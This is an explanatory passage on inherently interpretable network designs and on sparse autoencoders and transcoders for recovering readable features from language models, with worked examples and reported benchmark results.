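Requiring all weights to be non-negative allows features to share hidden units but prevents them from cancelling. In the earlier example, one hidden unit was close to zero for "horse" because contributions of −0.27 and 0.28 nearly cancelled. With non-negative weights and no bias, a unit is zero only if every dimension with a positive weight to it is zero, so a zero again means that those features are absent.

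If the weights and biases are all non-negative, the network reduces to a single affine map on non-negative inputs. For such an input x, every entry of Wx + b is at least zero, so ReLU leaves it unchanged. The next layer then also receives a non-negative input, and the same holds there. This network is weaker than Templeton's logistic regression because its coefficients can't be negative, so no theme can count against a label.

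Negative biases restore some non-linearity. A unit with weights of 0.5 on both "animal" and "pet" and a bias of −0.4 outputs 0.25 for "horse", which has values of 0.9 on "animal" and 0.4 on "pet". With the "animal" value alone it would output 0.05, and with the "pet" value alone it would output 0. The unit responds mainly to the combination, which a person could describe as "an animal that people keep".

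But these networks can compute only increasing, convex functions of the input. ReLU is increasing and convex, a sum of such functions with non-negative weights is again increasing and convex, and so is ReLU applied to that sum. The property therefore passes from layer to layer, with three consequences:

- Adding a theme never lowers the output, so "not" can't reduce the score of "good".
- The effect of a dimension never levels off. Doubling a review's values at least doubles the rise in its score, so the network can't treat one clear complaint as sufficient.
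- Two dimensions together raise the output at least as much as they do separately. The network therefore can't count two near-synonyms as a single piece of evidence.

Allowing negative weights in the output layer alone removes much of this restriction. Suppose "good" and "not" are dimensions with values of 0 or 1, and the hidden layer has the units

h₁ = ReLU(good) and h₂ = ReLU(good + not − 1).

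The score h₁ − 2h₂ is 1 for "good", −1 for "not good" and 0 for "not" alone. Both hidden units have non-negative weights and are easy to name; the second, for example, detects "not good". Another solution is to add an input 1 − x for every dimension x, so that the absence of a theme can count as evidence. An NNSE word with 51 active dimensions out of 1,000 would have at least 1,000 non-zero values out of 2,000, so the input would no longer be sparse.

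Researchers have used non-negativity mostly in autoencoders. Hosseini-Asl, Zurada and Nasraoui trained sparse autoencoders with a penalty on the square of every negative weight. On images, the hidden units came to represent parts such as the strokes of a digit. Non-negativity suits this task because an image is roughly a sum of its parts, so reconstructing it rarely requires evidence against a part, while classification often does.

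Non-negative weights also don't guarantee that a hidden unit has one meaning. They prevent cancellation, but a unit can still add up unrelated themes, as the earlier unit that mixed "food" and "law" did with weights of 1, 1 and 0.

### Wide layers with few active units

The next designs let the network form its own features instead of trying to preserve the input's dimensions, and they make it more likely that each hidden unit represents one feature. In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) aim for wide, sparse hidden layers. A wide layer has room to give each feature its own unit, and units interfere less with one another when few are active at a time.

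Yang and colleagues first tested this idea on small language models trained on chess games. Each game is a string of characters such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and the model predicts the next character. Chess is useful because the board provides objective features to look for. For every property of the board, the researchers found the hidden unit that predicted it best and recorded that unit's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. A model's coverage is the average of these scores over all properties. Widening the hidden layers raised coverage more efficiently than enlarging the whole model.

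A very wide layer is expensive, so their model, MoE-X, uses a mixture of experts. The layer contains several small networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. If expert j has hidden values z⁽ʲ⁾, an output matrix V⁽ʲ⁾ and a routing weight ωⱼ, the layer computes

y = Σⱼ ωⱼ V⁽ʲ⁾ z⁽ʲ⁾.

A mixture-of-experts layer is equivalent to a single wide layer whose hidden vector concatenates all the ωⱼz⁽ʲ⁾. In the chess model, eight experts with 2,048 units each form a layer of 16,384 units. Only two experts are active for any token, so at least three quarters of the units are zero.

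The usual GELU function leaves nearly every unit in the active experts non-zero. Replacing it with ReLU reduced the average number of active units from about 4,091 to about 166, a density of 1%.

MoE-X also changes the router, which in other models learns only to improve predictions. The new router favours experts that will have few active units, and it estimates their number without running them. It treats the weights that an expert applies to input dimension i as draws from a normal distribution with mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ. Each hidden sum then also follows a normal distribution, and the expected number of active units among D is

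D · Φ( Σᵢ μᵢxᵢ / √(Σᵢ σᵢ²xᵢ²) ),

where Φ(x) is again the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Suppose two experts with 2,048 units receive the toy vector for "horse", and both have weights with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the weights of one average −0.1 and those of the other −0.2, the formula predicts about 520 and 190 active units, so the router prefers the second. In tests, the router's scores closely tracked the real numbers, with a correlation stronger than −0.95. Because training also adjusts the weights through this formula, it pushes the experts towards sparser activity.

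The table compares chess models with the same number of active parameters. Reconstruction measures how well the hidden units' activity recovers the board. The Switch Transformer is a standard mixture of experts.

| Model | Prediction loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, GELU | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense, ReLU | 0.215 | 0.312 | 0.581 |
| Switch Transformer | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
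| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

Most of the gain in coverage came with the switch to a mixture of experts, which has four times as many total hidden units as the dense models. ReLU alone made the dense model less interpretable on both coverage and reconstruction. Inside the experts, ReLU raised reconstruction from 0.734 to 0.829 but slightly lowered coverage, and the new router added little to either. The evidence that width helps is therefore stronger than the evidence that sparsity does, at least for coverage.

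Yang and colleagues trained MoE-X on ordinary web text. To measure interpretability, they had a language model read passages that activated a unit, write a short explanation, and use that explanation to judge which other passages would activate the unit. On 1,000 randomly chosen units, the small version of MoE-X scored as well as the features a sparse autoencoder had extracted from GPT-2, and the medium version scored better. The test used no human raters and covered one layer of each model.

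The small MoE-X reached a perplexity of 19.42 on a collection of web pages, compared with 22.83 for the small GPT-2 and 18.36 for the Switch Transformer. But MoE-X used 180 million active parameters per token, compared with GPT-2's 124 million, and its eight experts take up much more memory. The Switch Transformer is a fairer comparison, and it suggests that the changes for interpretability did little harm to performance. The small MoE-X was slightly worse than the Switch Transformer on three of four text collections, and the medium one on two.

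Nothing links the units in MoE-X to the dimensions of a readable embedding, so people have to name them from scratch in each layer. MoE-X makes only selected parts of the network sparse, as k-sparse layers do in sentence autoencoders, and the residual stream that connects its layers remains dense.

### Networks with few connections

A unit in MoE-X can still take input from every value in the residual stream. OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers (Gao et al., 2025) limit each unit's connections. Training keeps only the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero, so each unit reads from and writes to only a few others. This resembles the earlier result that a sparse input can affect only a limited number of outputs when each column of the matrix has few non-zero entries.

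Gao and colleagues measured interpretability by the size of circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular task. They used simple tasks on Python code, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as many units as possible while the rest still performed well, then counted the remaining connections. The circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same prediction loss. In the quotation mark task, people could follow the whole calculation. One unit detects quotation marks, another distinguishes the two types, and an attention head carries the answer to the end of the string.

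Small circuits are useful because they show how a model combines features, which a list of named units does not. But weight-sparse models need far more computing power than MoE-X. Gao and colleagues estimate that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much as dense models of similar ability, partly because current chips handle scattered zeros inefficiently. The tasks studied were also much simpler than the ones people normally use language models for.

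### Named concepts before the output

Readable features can also enter near the end of a network, where fewer later operations can mix them. In a concept bottleneck, a network first predicts a set of named concepts and then calculates its answer from them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) adapts this idea to Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model with eight billion parameters. It learns to fill in masked tokens instead of always predicting the next one.

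An ordinary transformer turns each position in the text into a hidden vector h. Steerling then writes this vector as a sum of three parts:

h = k + u + ε.

The known part k adds up the vectors of named concepts, each multiplied by an activation between 0 and 1. The unknown part u does the same for concepts without names. The residual ε is whatever remains. If w is the output layer's weight vector for a token, the token's score is

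h·w = k·w + u·w + ε·w,

and the first term splits further into one contribution per named concept. Each contribution is exact, as in Templeton's logistic regression.

The exactness of the split is weak evidence of readability, because ε is defined as the remainder and the three parts therefore add up to h for any concept vectors, even random ones. The split is informative only if ε is small and the vectors represent the concepts they are named after, so training has to achieve both.

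Madsen and colleagues used language models to tag samples of text and grouped the tags into a library of about 33,700 concepts. A classifier then labelled 11 billion passages. The labels show that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage but not at which token, so training combines the activations k₁, k₂, … of a concept across the passage:

1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃) ….

Activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 give 0.64, the probability that the concept occurs at least once if the tokens are independent. The loss compares this number with the label. Other losses train the unknown part to capture what the known part misses and discourage the two from carrying the same information. Training also randomly drops the residual so the model doesn't rely on it too much.

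For part of training, the true labels replace the predicted activations. This counters concept leakage, in which a concept's activation encodes more than its name describes. For example, the activation for "sports" might also encode a person's gender. Its contribution to the output would still be exact, but its name would mislead the reader about what it represents.

The activations come from a sigmoid, which never reaches zero, so without a cut-off every concept would contribute to every token. In a later stage of training, the researchers imposed sparsity by keeping only the 32 strongest known and 128 strongest unknown concepts at each position. A reader still has up to 160 contributions to consider for a single token.

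### How much the named concepts explain

In the final base model, the known and unknown parts together account for 87.6% of the score, and the residual accounts for the other 12.4%. The researchers kept the residual because removing it from a smaller test model reduced performance too much.

The 87.6% figure combines the known and unknown concept parts, so it doesn't show how much the known, named concepts contribute. If the named concepts add 2 to a token's score, the unknown part adds 6 and the residual adds 1.2, the two concept parts make up 87% of the total, but the named concepts make up only 22%. The measure also uses absolute values, which hides cancellation. If the three terms are instead 5, −4 and 1, the concept parts account for 90% by this measure, but the residual supplies half of the final score of 2.

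Madsen and colleagues tested the concept library with human annotators in two ways. In the first test, nine annotators saw only words typical of a concept's passages, for 100 concepts. They judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of their responses and found them incoherent in 17%. In the second, on 34 concepts, annotators rated the library's names at 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.50 for names that other people had written. These results support the library but don't show what the model learned. To test that, the researchers had a language model rate how well each concept's name matched the tokens that its vector promotes most strongly. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5.

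A more direct test of whether a concept's vector means what its name suggests is to add it to the hidden layers and see whether the model writes about the concept. After the first stage of training, about a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers added their vectors. A second stage, which included practice with added vectors, raised the average score for the concept's presence in the text from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2. The practice probably contributed little, because in a shorter trial the score reached 1.21 without it and 1.24 with it. The final model's text scored 1.06 for quality, whereas asking for the concept in the prompt had given much better text, at 1.59, but a lower concept score, 0.91. The vectors influence the output as intended, but often make the text less fluent.

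To estimate how the concept module affects performance, the researchers trained smaller models with and without it on compute budgets spanning three orders of magnitude. The module only slightly changed how loss varied with compute, and its share of the parameters fell from about 89% in a model of 10 million parameters to 4% in Steerling. The residual's share of the score also fell as models grew. Two extrapolations from the small models gave residual shares of 8.5% and 15.6% for Steerling, and the actual value fell between them.

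Steerling came within about 10% of the average score of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Guide Labs, which developed Steerling, reported these figures. The comparison doesn't show how much the concept module lowers the score, because it doesn't include an otherwise identical eight-billion-parameter model without the module. None of the seven benchmarks test coding. On two coding tests reported separately, Steerling solved 8.5% and 11.0% of the problems.

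Even a perfect concept layer would explain only the last step of a prediction. It might show that "Mediterranean cuisine" raised the score of "olive", but not how the transformer below detected that concept from the words in the prompt. Madsen and colleagues make the same distinction and do not claim that the whole model is understandable.

### Sums of word senses

Backpack language models, which Hewitt and colleagues introduced in 2023, tie the final sum to the input words. Each word has several fixed sense vectors, which training intends to capture different aspects of its use. If s(j, m) is sense m of the word at position j, the vector for predicting the next word at position i is

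oᵢ = Σⱼ Σₘ αᵢⱼₘ s(j, m),

where the weights αᵢⱼₘ are non-negative. A transformer reads the whole context and sets these weights, but it can't add content of its own to the sum. The score of each possible next word therefore splits exactly into contributions from the senses of the words in the text.

The design leaves no residual, so the visible terms account for the whole prediction. It resembles the direct path from a transformer's embedding to its output, except that the context controls how much each sense counts. A sense's effect is otherwise the same wherever it appears, so a person can study it once and change it everywhere. Steerling's concept vectors are fixed in the same way, but their activations aren't tied to particular input words.

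The senses come without labels, so people have to interpret each one from the words it promotes, and a single sense can mix several kinds of association. The weights are also opaque because an ordinary transformer calculates them. A Backpack model with 170 million parameters reached about the same prediction loss as a GPT-2 model with 124 million, so at this small scale the design needed roughly a third more parameters.

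In principle, the active dimensions of a sparse non-negative embedding could replace the senses. Each dimension would have a fixed vector of effects on the next word, and a network would weight it according to the context. The contribution of the "food" dimension of "salmon" would then remain visible in the prediction, even though the network that sets the weights is opaque.

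## Recovering readable features after training

Researchers can also leave a network dense and analyze its hidden vectors after training. A separate model computes a sparse non-negative code for each hidden vector, and people read the code instead. The network keeps using its dense vectors, so its predictions stay the same, but the code only approximates those vectors.

### From word vectors to language models

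A hidden vector is a dense list of numbers, like a GloVe vector, so the methods that rewrite word embeddings on new axes also work on hidden vectors. *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* applied one of these methods to the hidden vectors of transformers in 2021. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues and Cunningham and colleagues extracted readable features from small language models with sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild a vector from a wider code with few active units. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic.

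Adly Templeton, the first author, had earlier written "Word Equations", and ended it by hoping to learn how its methods apply to deep learning models. The later paper lists SPINE and the sparse vectors of Faruqui and colleagues among its forerunners.

Hidden vectors lack the ready-made names that features had in "Word Equations", so people or language models have to name an autoencoder's features afterwards. But an autoencoder eases a problem Templeton had warned about, which is that sparse coding can give very different codes to similar dense vectors because it solves a new optimisation problem for each one. An encoder with a ReLU is a continuous function, so a small enough change in the input makes only a small change in the code.

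### The encoder and loss beside those of SPINE

For a hidden vector x, the autoencoder of Templeton and colleagues computes a code f and a reconstruction x̂:

f = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ),

x̂ = W_d f + b_d.

Each unit of the code is called a feature, and column dᵢ of W_d is its direction in the space of hidden vectors. Training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖.

SPINE has the same two affine maps and the same reconstruction loss.

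| | SPINE | *Scaling Monosemanticity* |
|---|---|---|
| Input | One vector per word | One hidden vector per token in its context |
| Activation function | ReLU capped at 1 | ReLU |
| Width of the code | 1,000 | About 1, 4 or 34 million |
| Sparsity terms | A limit on each unit's average and a penalty on values between 0 and 1 | L1 penalty, weighted by the length of each direction |
| Use of the code | Replaces the word vector | Describes a vector the network keeps using |

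Without the cap, a value in the code can record a feature's strength, however large, which suits hidden vectors but would break SPINE's second sparsity term. The L1 penalty is close to the one Subramanian and colleagues tried and rejected because it worsened reconstruction. Weighting it by ‖dᵢ‖ serves the same purpose as NNSE's limit on the length of dictionary rows. SPINE's printed objective has no such safeguard, so tiny hidden values with correspondingly large output weights could reconstruct the vectors equally well and bring both sparsity terms close to zero.

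The change of input matters more to a reader than the change of penalty. SPINE gives "mint" a single code that covers herbs, coins and any other sense in the word vector. A hidden vector in the middle of a language model reflects the surrounding text, so the code for "mint" in a recipe can leave out the coin sense. Features can also stand for things no single word expresses. Templeton and colleagues found features for sarcasm and for errors in code. They also found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that responded to images of the bridge as well as text, although they had trained the autoencoder only on text.

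On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, at most 0.0009% of the 34 million in the largest autoencoder. In NNSE, 5.1% of a word's dimensions are active, but that is only about 51 dimensions, so the reader of a hidden vector may have more active features to look at. In a sample of ten million tokens, 2% of the features in the smallest autoencoder never became active, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which leaves about 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million working features.

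### Rules for which features stay active

An L1 penalty makes active values too small. In the NNSE example, it turned a match of 0.8 into an amount of 0.775, and the same shrinkage affects hidden vectors. Templeton and colleagues believe this shrinkage significantly harms their autoencoders. Newer designs avoid it by deciding which features are active separately from how large their values are.

- A TopK autoencoder keeps the k largest values and sets the others to zero, like the k-sparse layer in the sentence autoencoders.
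- BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a whole batch during training, so some tokens get more features than others.
- JumpReLU passes a value on unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise outputs zero.
- A gated autoencoder computes the choice of features and their sizes in separate steps and applies the L1 penalty only to the choice.

Suppose one token has the values (0.9, 0.6, 0.5, 0.1) and another has (0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0). With k = 2, TopK keeps two values for each. BatchTopK keeps the four largest of the eight, three from the first token and one from the second.

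In *AdaptiveK*, Yao, Zhang and Du (2025) set the number of features from an estimate of how complex the text is. They had a language model rate texts from 0 to 10 and trained a linear model to predict the rating from the hidden vector. In one example, their autoencoder used between 103 and 394 features, depending on the text. They report that, across ten language models, this method gave better reconstruction and interpretability than fixed rules.

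### Whether the code matches what the network uses

A hidden vector equals its reconstruction plus an error, x = x̂ + ε. The features account only for x̂, but the network also uses ε. Templeton and colleagues' reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the hidden vectors, so the readable features could leave up to 35% unexplained.

A more direct check replaces x with x̂ inside the running model and measures how much worse the model predicts the next token. If L is the ordinary loss, L₀ the loss with a vector of zeros in place of x, and L′ the loss with x̂, then the share of the loss recovered is

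(L₀ − L′) / (L₀ − L).

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) reports this share for autoencoders of different sizes on one layer of GPT-2 Small, whose hidden vectors have 768 values.

| Features | Active per token | Squared error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 91.5% |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 96.5% |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 98.0% |

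The percentages make the recovery look better than it is, because they are measured against a model fed zeros, which predicts very badly. Suppose the loss is 3 normally and 10 with zeros. Recovering 98% then means a loss of 3.14, which raises perplexity by about 15%. An increase of that size could make a much larger model predict only as well as a considerably weaker one.

Even a perfect reconstruction wouldn't show that the network uses the features separately. To test this, researchers change one feature and see what the model does. Setting feature i to a value c means replacing x with

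x + (c − fᵢ)dᵢ,

which leaves the other features and the error as they were. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that is active in dialogue and on mentions of assistants. Asked who it was, the model normally replied that it was an AI made by Anthropic. With the feature set to minus twice its highest value, it replied that it was a person there to help.

The feature's direction clearly influences the answer as its name suggests. However, a ReLU code never contains negative values, so the experiment used a value the feature never takes. The result is weaker evidence about what the feature does at ordinary strength. Templeton and colleagues also compared features with directions computed by subtracting the hidden vectors for a few negative examples from those for positive ones. In most cases these simpler directions didn't change the model's behaviour as expected, even where the features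 did. They caution that this comparison used very few examples.

### Transcoders

Features recovered before and after a dense layer describe its input and output but not how the layer turns one into the other, because its hidden units still mix the features.

A transcoder approximates the layer's computation. It reads the layer's input x, computes a wide sparse code, and tries to produce the layer's output y instead of rebuilding x:

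z = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ),

with a loss of ‖y − (W_d z + b_d)‖² plus a sparsity term. The transcoder is a wide, sparse substitute for the dense layer. MoE-X builds such a layer into the network from the beginning, while a transcoder imitates one that already exists.

Transcoders let us read the connections between features in different layers. Suppose a feature for fruit in an early transcoder has the direction d = (0.6, 0.8), and a feature for recipes in a later one has input weights e = (0.5, −0.1). Their inner product is 0.22. If the fruit feature has a value of 2, it adds 0.44 to the recipe feature's sum through the residual stream. Leaving aside normalisation and the routes through other layers, the coefficient of 0.22 is the same for every text. As Leask and colleagues note, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda used transcoders to simplify the analysis of how GPT-2 handles "greater than" comparisons.

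If a network's input is a sparse non-negative word embedding, a transcoder trained on the first layer would give each named dimension a fixed weight on each new feature. A reader could then see how much "food" and "animal" contribute to a feature for recipes. The feature would still need a name, and the ReLU would still make the two dimensions interact.

Transcoders also leave errors, and a transcoder can nearly match a layer's output while computing it differently. Feature directions also overlap. In a residual stream with 1,280 values, two random vectors of length 1 typically have an inner product of about ±0.03, so nearly every pair of features has a small connection that may mean nothing. Templeton and colleagues are increasingly worried that this interference will make circuits hard to understand. They also suspect that networks spread some features over several layers, which a transcoder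 for a single layer can't capture.

### Text embeddings and classical dictionary learning

In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) worked on a problem closer to SPINE's. They trained TopK autoencoders on the dense vectors of about 425,000 abstracts from astronomy and machine learning papers, with one vector per abstract. The autoencoders had 3,072 to 9,216 features, of which 16 to 64 were active per abstract. They could also steer a search engine towards or away from a topic by changing a feature and rebuilding the vector.

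To test readability, they asked a language model to label each feature after showing it the five abstracts that activated the feature most strongly and some that didn't activate it. A second model used the label to predict which of six other abstracts would activate the feature. The median correlation between its confidence and the correct answers was 0.85 to 0.98 for astronomy and 0.65 to 0.71 for machine learning. This test is harder than word intrusion in one respect, because the activating abstracts shown to the second model were drawn at random from all those that activated the feature, not just the top ones.

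Scores fell as the number of features grew, probably because finer distinctions are harder to label. With k fixed, reconstruction error fell slowly, in proportion to n^(−α), where n is the number of features and α is between 0.12 and 0.18. Doubling the number of features therefore cuts the error by 8% to 12%. If the trend continued, halving the error would take between 47 and 320 times as many features.

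The encoder could be causing the slow improvement. Finding the best sparse code for a vector is a hard combinatorial problem, and an autoencoder attempts it with one matrix multiplication. *DB-KSVD* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2026) tests a stronger method, adapted from a classical algorithm that picks directions one at a time, subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next, and then updates the directions in turn. The adaptation cut the running time from weeks to minutes. On two language models, its results were competitive with those of autoencoders on six standard measures, so the simple encoder doesn't seem to be the main obstacle.

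Valentin and colleagues also discuss when a sparse code is unique. Let μ be the largest absolute inner product between any two directions of length 1. A code with k active features is certain to be the only one that sparse if

k < ½(1 + 1/μ).

With m directions in d dimensions, μ is at least √((m − d) / (d(m − 1))). Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 values per hidden vector. With 32 times as many features, μ is at least 0.0205, so the guarantee covers at most 24 active features, even for the best possible set of directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used 80 to 320 active features on this model in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that these codes are unique, though they may be, because its condition is sufficient but not necessary.

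### Different sizes find different features

Leask and colleagues asked whether autoencoders find one complete set of basic features. To test this, they moved features from a larger GPT-2 autoencoder into a smaller one. A feature that improved the reconstruction captured something the smaller autoencoder had missed, while a feature that made it worse duplicated content the smaller one already covered.

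Features from a larger autoencoder that had no close match in the next smaller one tended to improve the smaller one when added to it. In one comparison, 657 of the larger autoencoder's 1,536 features had no close match among the smaller one's 768. One of those 657 responded to the phrase "make sure". On text containing that phrase, the smaller autoencoder's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger one's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52.

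Larger autoencoders add missing features, but they also combine old ones. Suppose a network stores three colours and three shapes as separate directions. A small autoencoder can learn these six features and use two for a blue square. A larger one can learn all nine combinations and use a single feature for each, which is sparser but less basic. If the directions for "blue" and "square" have length 1 and are at right angles, the combined feature lowers the L1 penalty from 2 to √2, about 1.41. The toy embedding had the same problem, since giving each word its own axis gave a lower penalty than using themes.

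To see how common such combinations are, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 feature directions of the first. The second autoencoder approximated each direction by combining about four of 2,304 more basic ones. The feature for Albert Einstein, for example, split into parts that included science, famous people and German. The 2,304 directions explained 55% of the variance in the original directions. A language model given only the descriptions of a feature's parts picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

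Many features are therefore readable without being basic. Leask and colleagues suggest choosing the autoencoder size that suits the task, which is reasonable for someone looking for a known concept. But it means that the claim "the network has a feature for Einstein" is partly about the autoencoder. Templeton and colleagues doubt that they came close to finding all the features of Claude 3 Sonnet, and estimate that doing so for every layer would take more computing power than training the model did.

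### Comparisons with random features

Korznikov and colleagues tested autoencoders on artificial vectors whose true features they knew. They created 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each vector by adding up positive amounts of about 20 of them. The autoencoders had exactly 3,200 features and the right level of sparsity.

When all features were equally common, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and a third design explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, with BatchTopK finding three of the 3,200. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, the four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, almost all of them common ones. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features, and the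 choice of sparsity rule can greatly affect how many it recovers.

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so for Gemma-2-2B the researchers compared ordinary autoencoders with partly random versions. They froze the encoder or the decoder at its random starting values, or limited how far each decoder direction could move from its start. The table gives their summary of the results.

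| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automatic interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts with single features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing facts by changing features | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The gaps are small, so these measures can't show that an autoencoder has learned meaningful directions. This also weakens the case for DB-KSVD, since a method may score competitively on such benchmarks without finding the right features.

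The limited-movement version is less random than it sounds. Each direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value, which allows a turn of about 37 degrees. Among 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the one closest to a given feature has a cosine of about 0.1 with it. Turning that direction 37 degrees towards the feature raises the cosine to nearly 0.7, so this version could learn a good deal. Fully freezing the encoder or decoder is a stricter test, although the other half of the autoencoder still learns from the data.

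*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) randomised the language model instead of the autoencoder. Features from transformers with random weights got interpretability scores similar to those from trained ones, probably because an untrained transformer still passes on which token is at each position, and a feature for a single token is easy to describe. A good score can therefore reflect the structure of the text rather than anything the network has learned. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) continues the debate, and its subtitle refers to "hidden polysemanticity and redundancy".

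A network that takes sparse non-negative word embeddings as input would be a fairer test of sparse autoencoders than artificial vectors or an ordinary language model. Its first layer computes Wx + b, which is a bias plus a few columns of W, each multiplied by a positive number. Sparse autoencoders assume this kind of sum. The true features are known, because each column of W is the direction of one embedding dimension, such as "food". Researchers could train an autoencoder on these sums and count how many of the embedding's named dimensions it recovers, then repeat the count after the activation function and in later layers.
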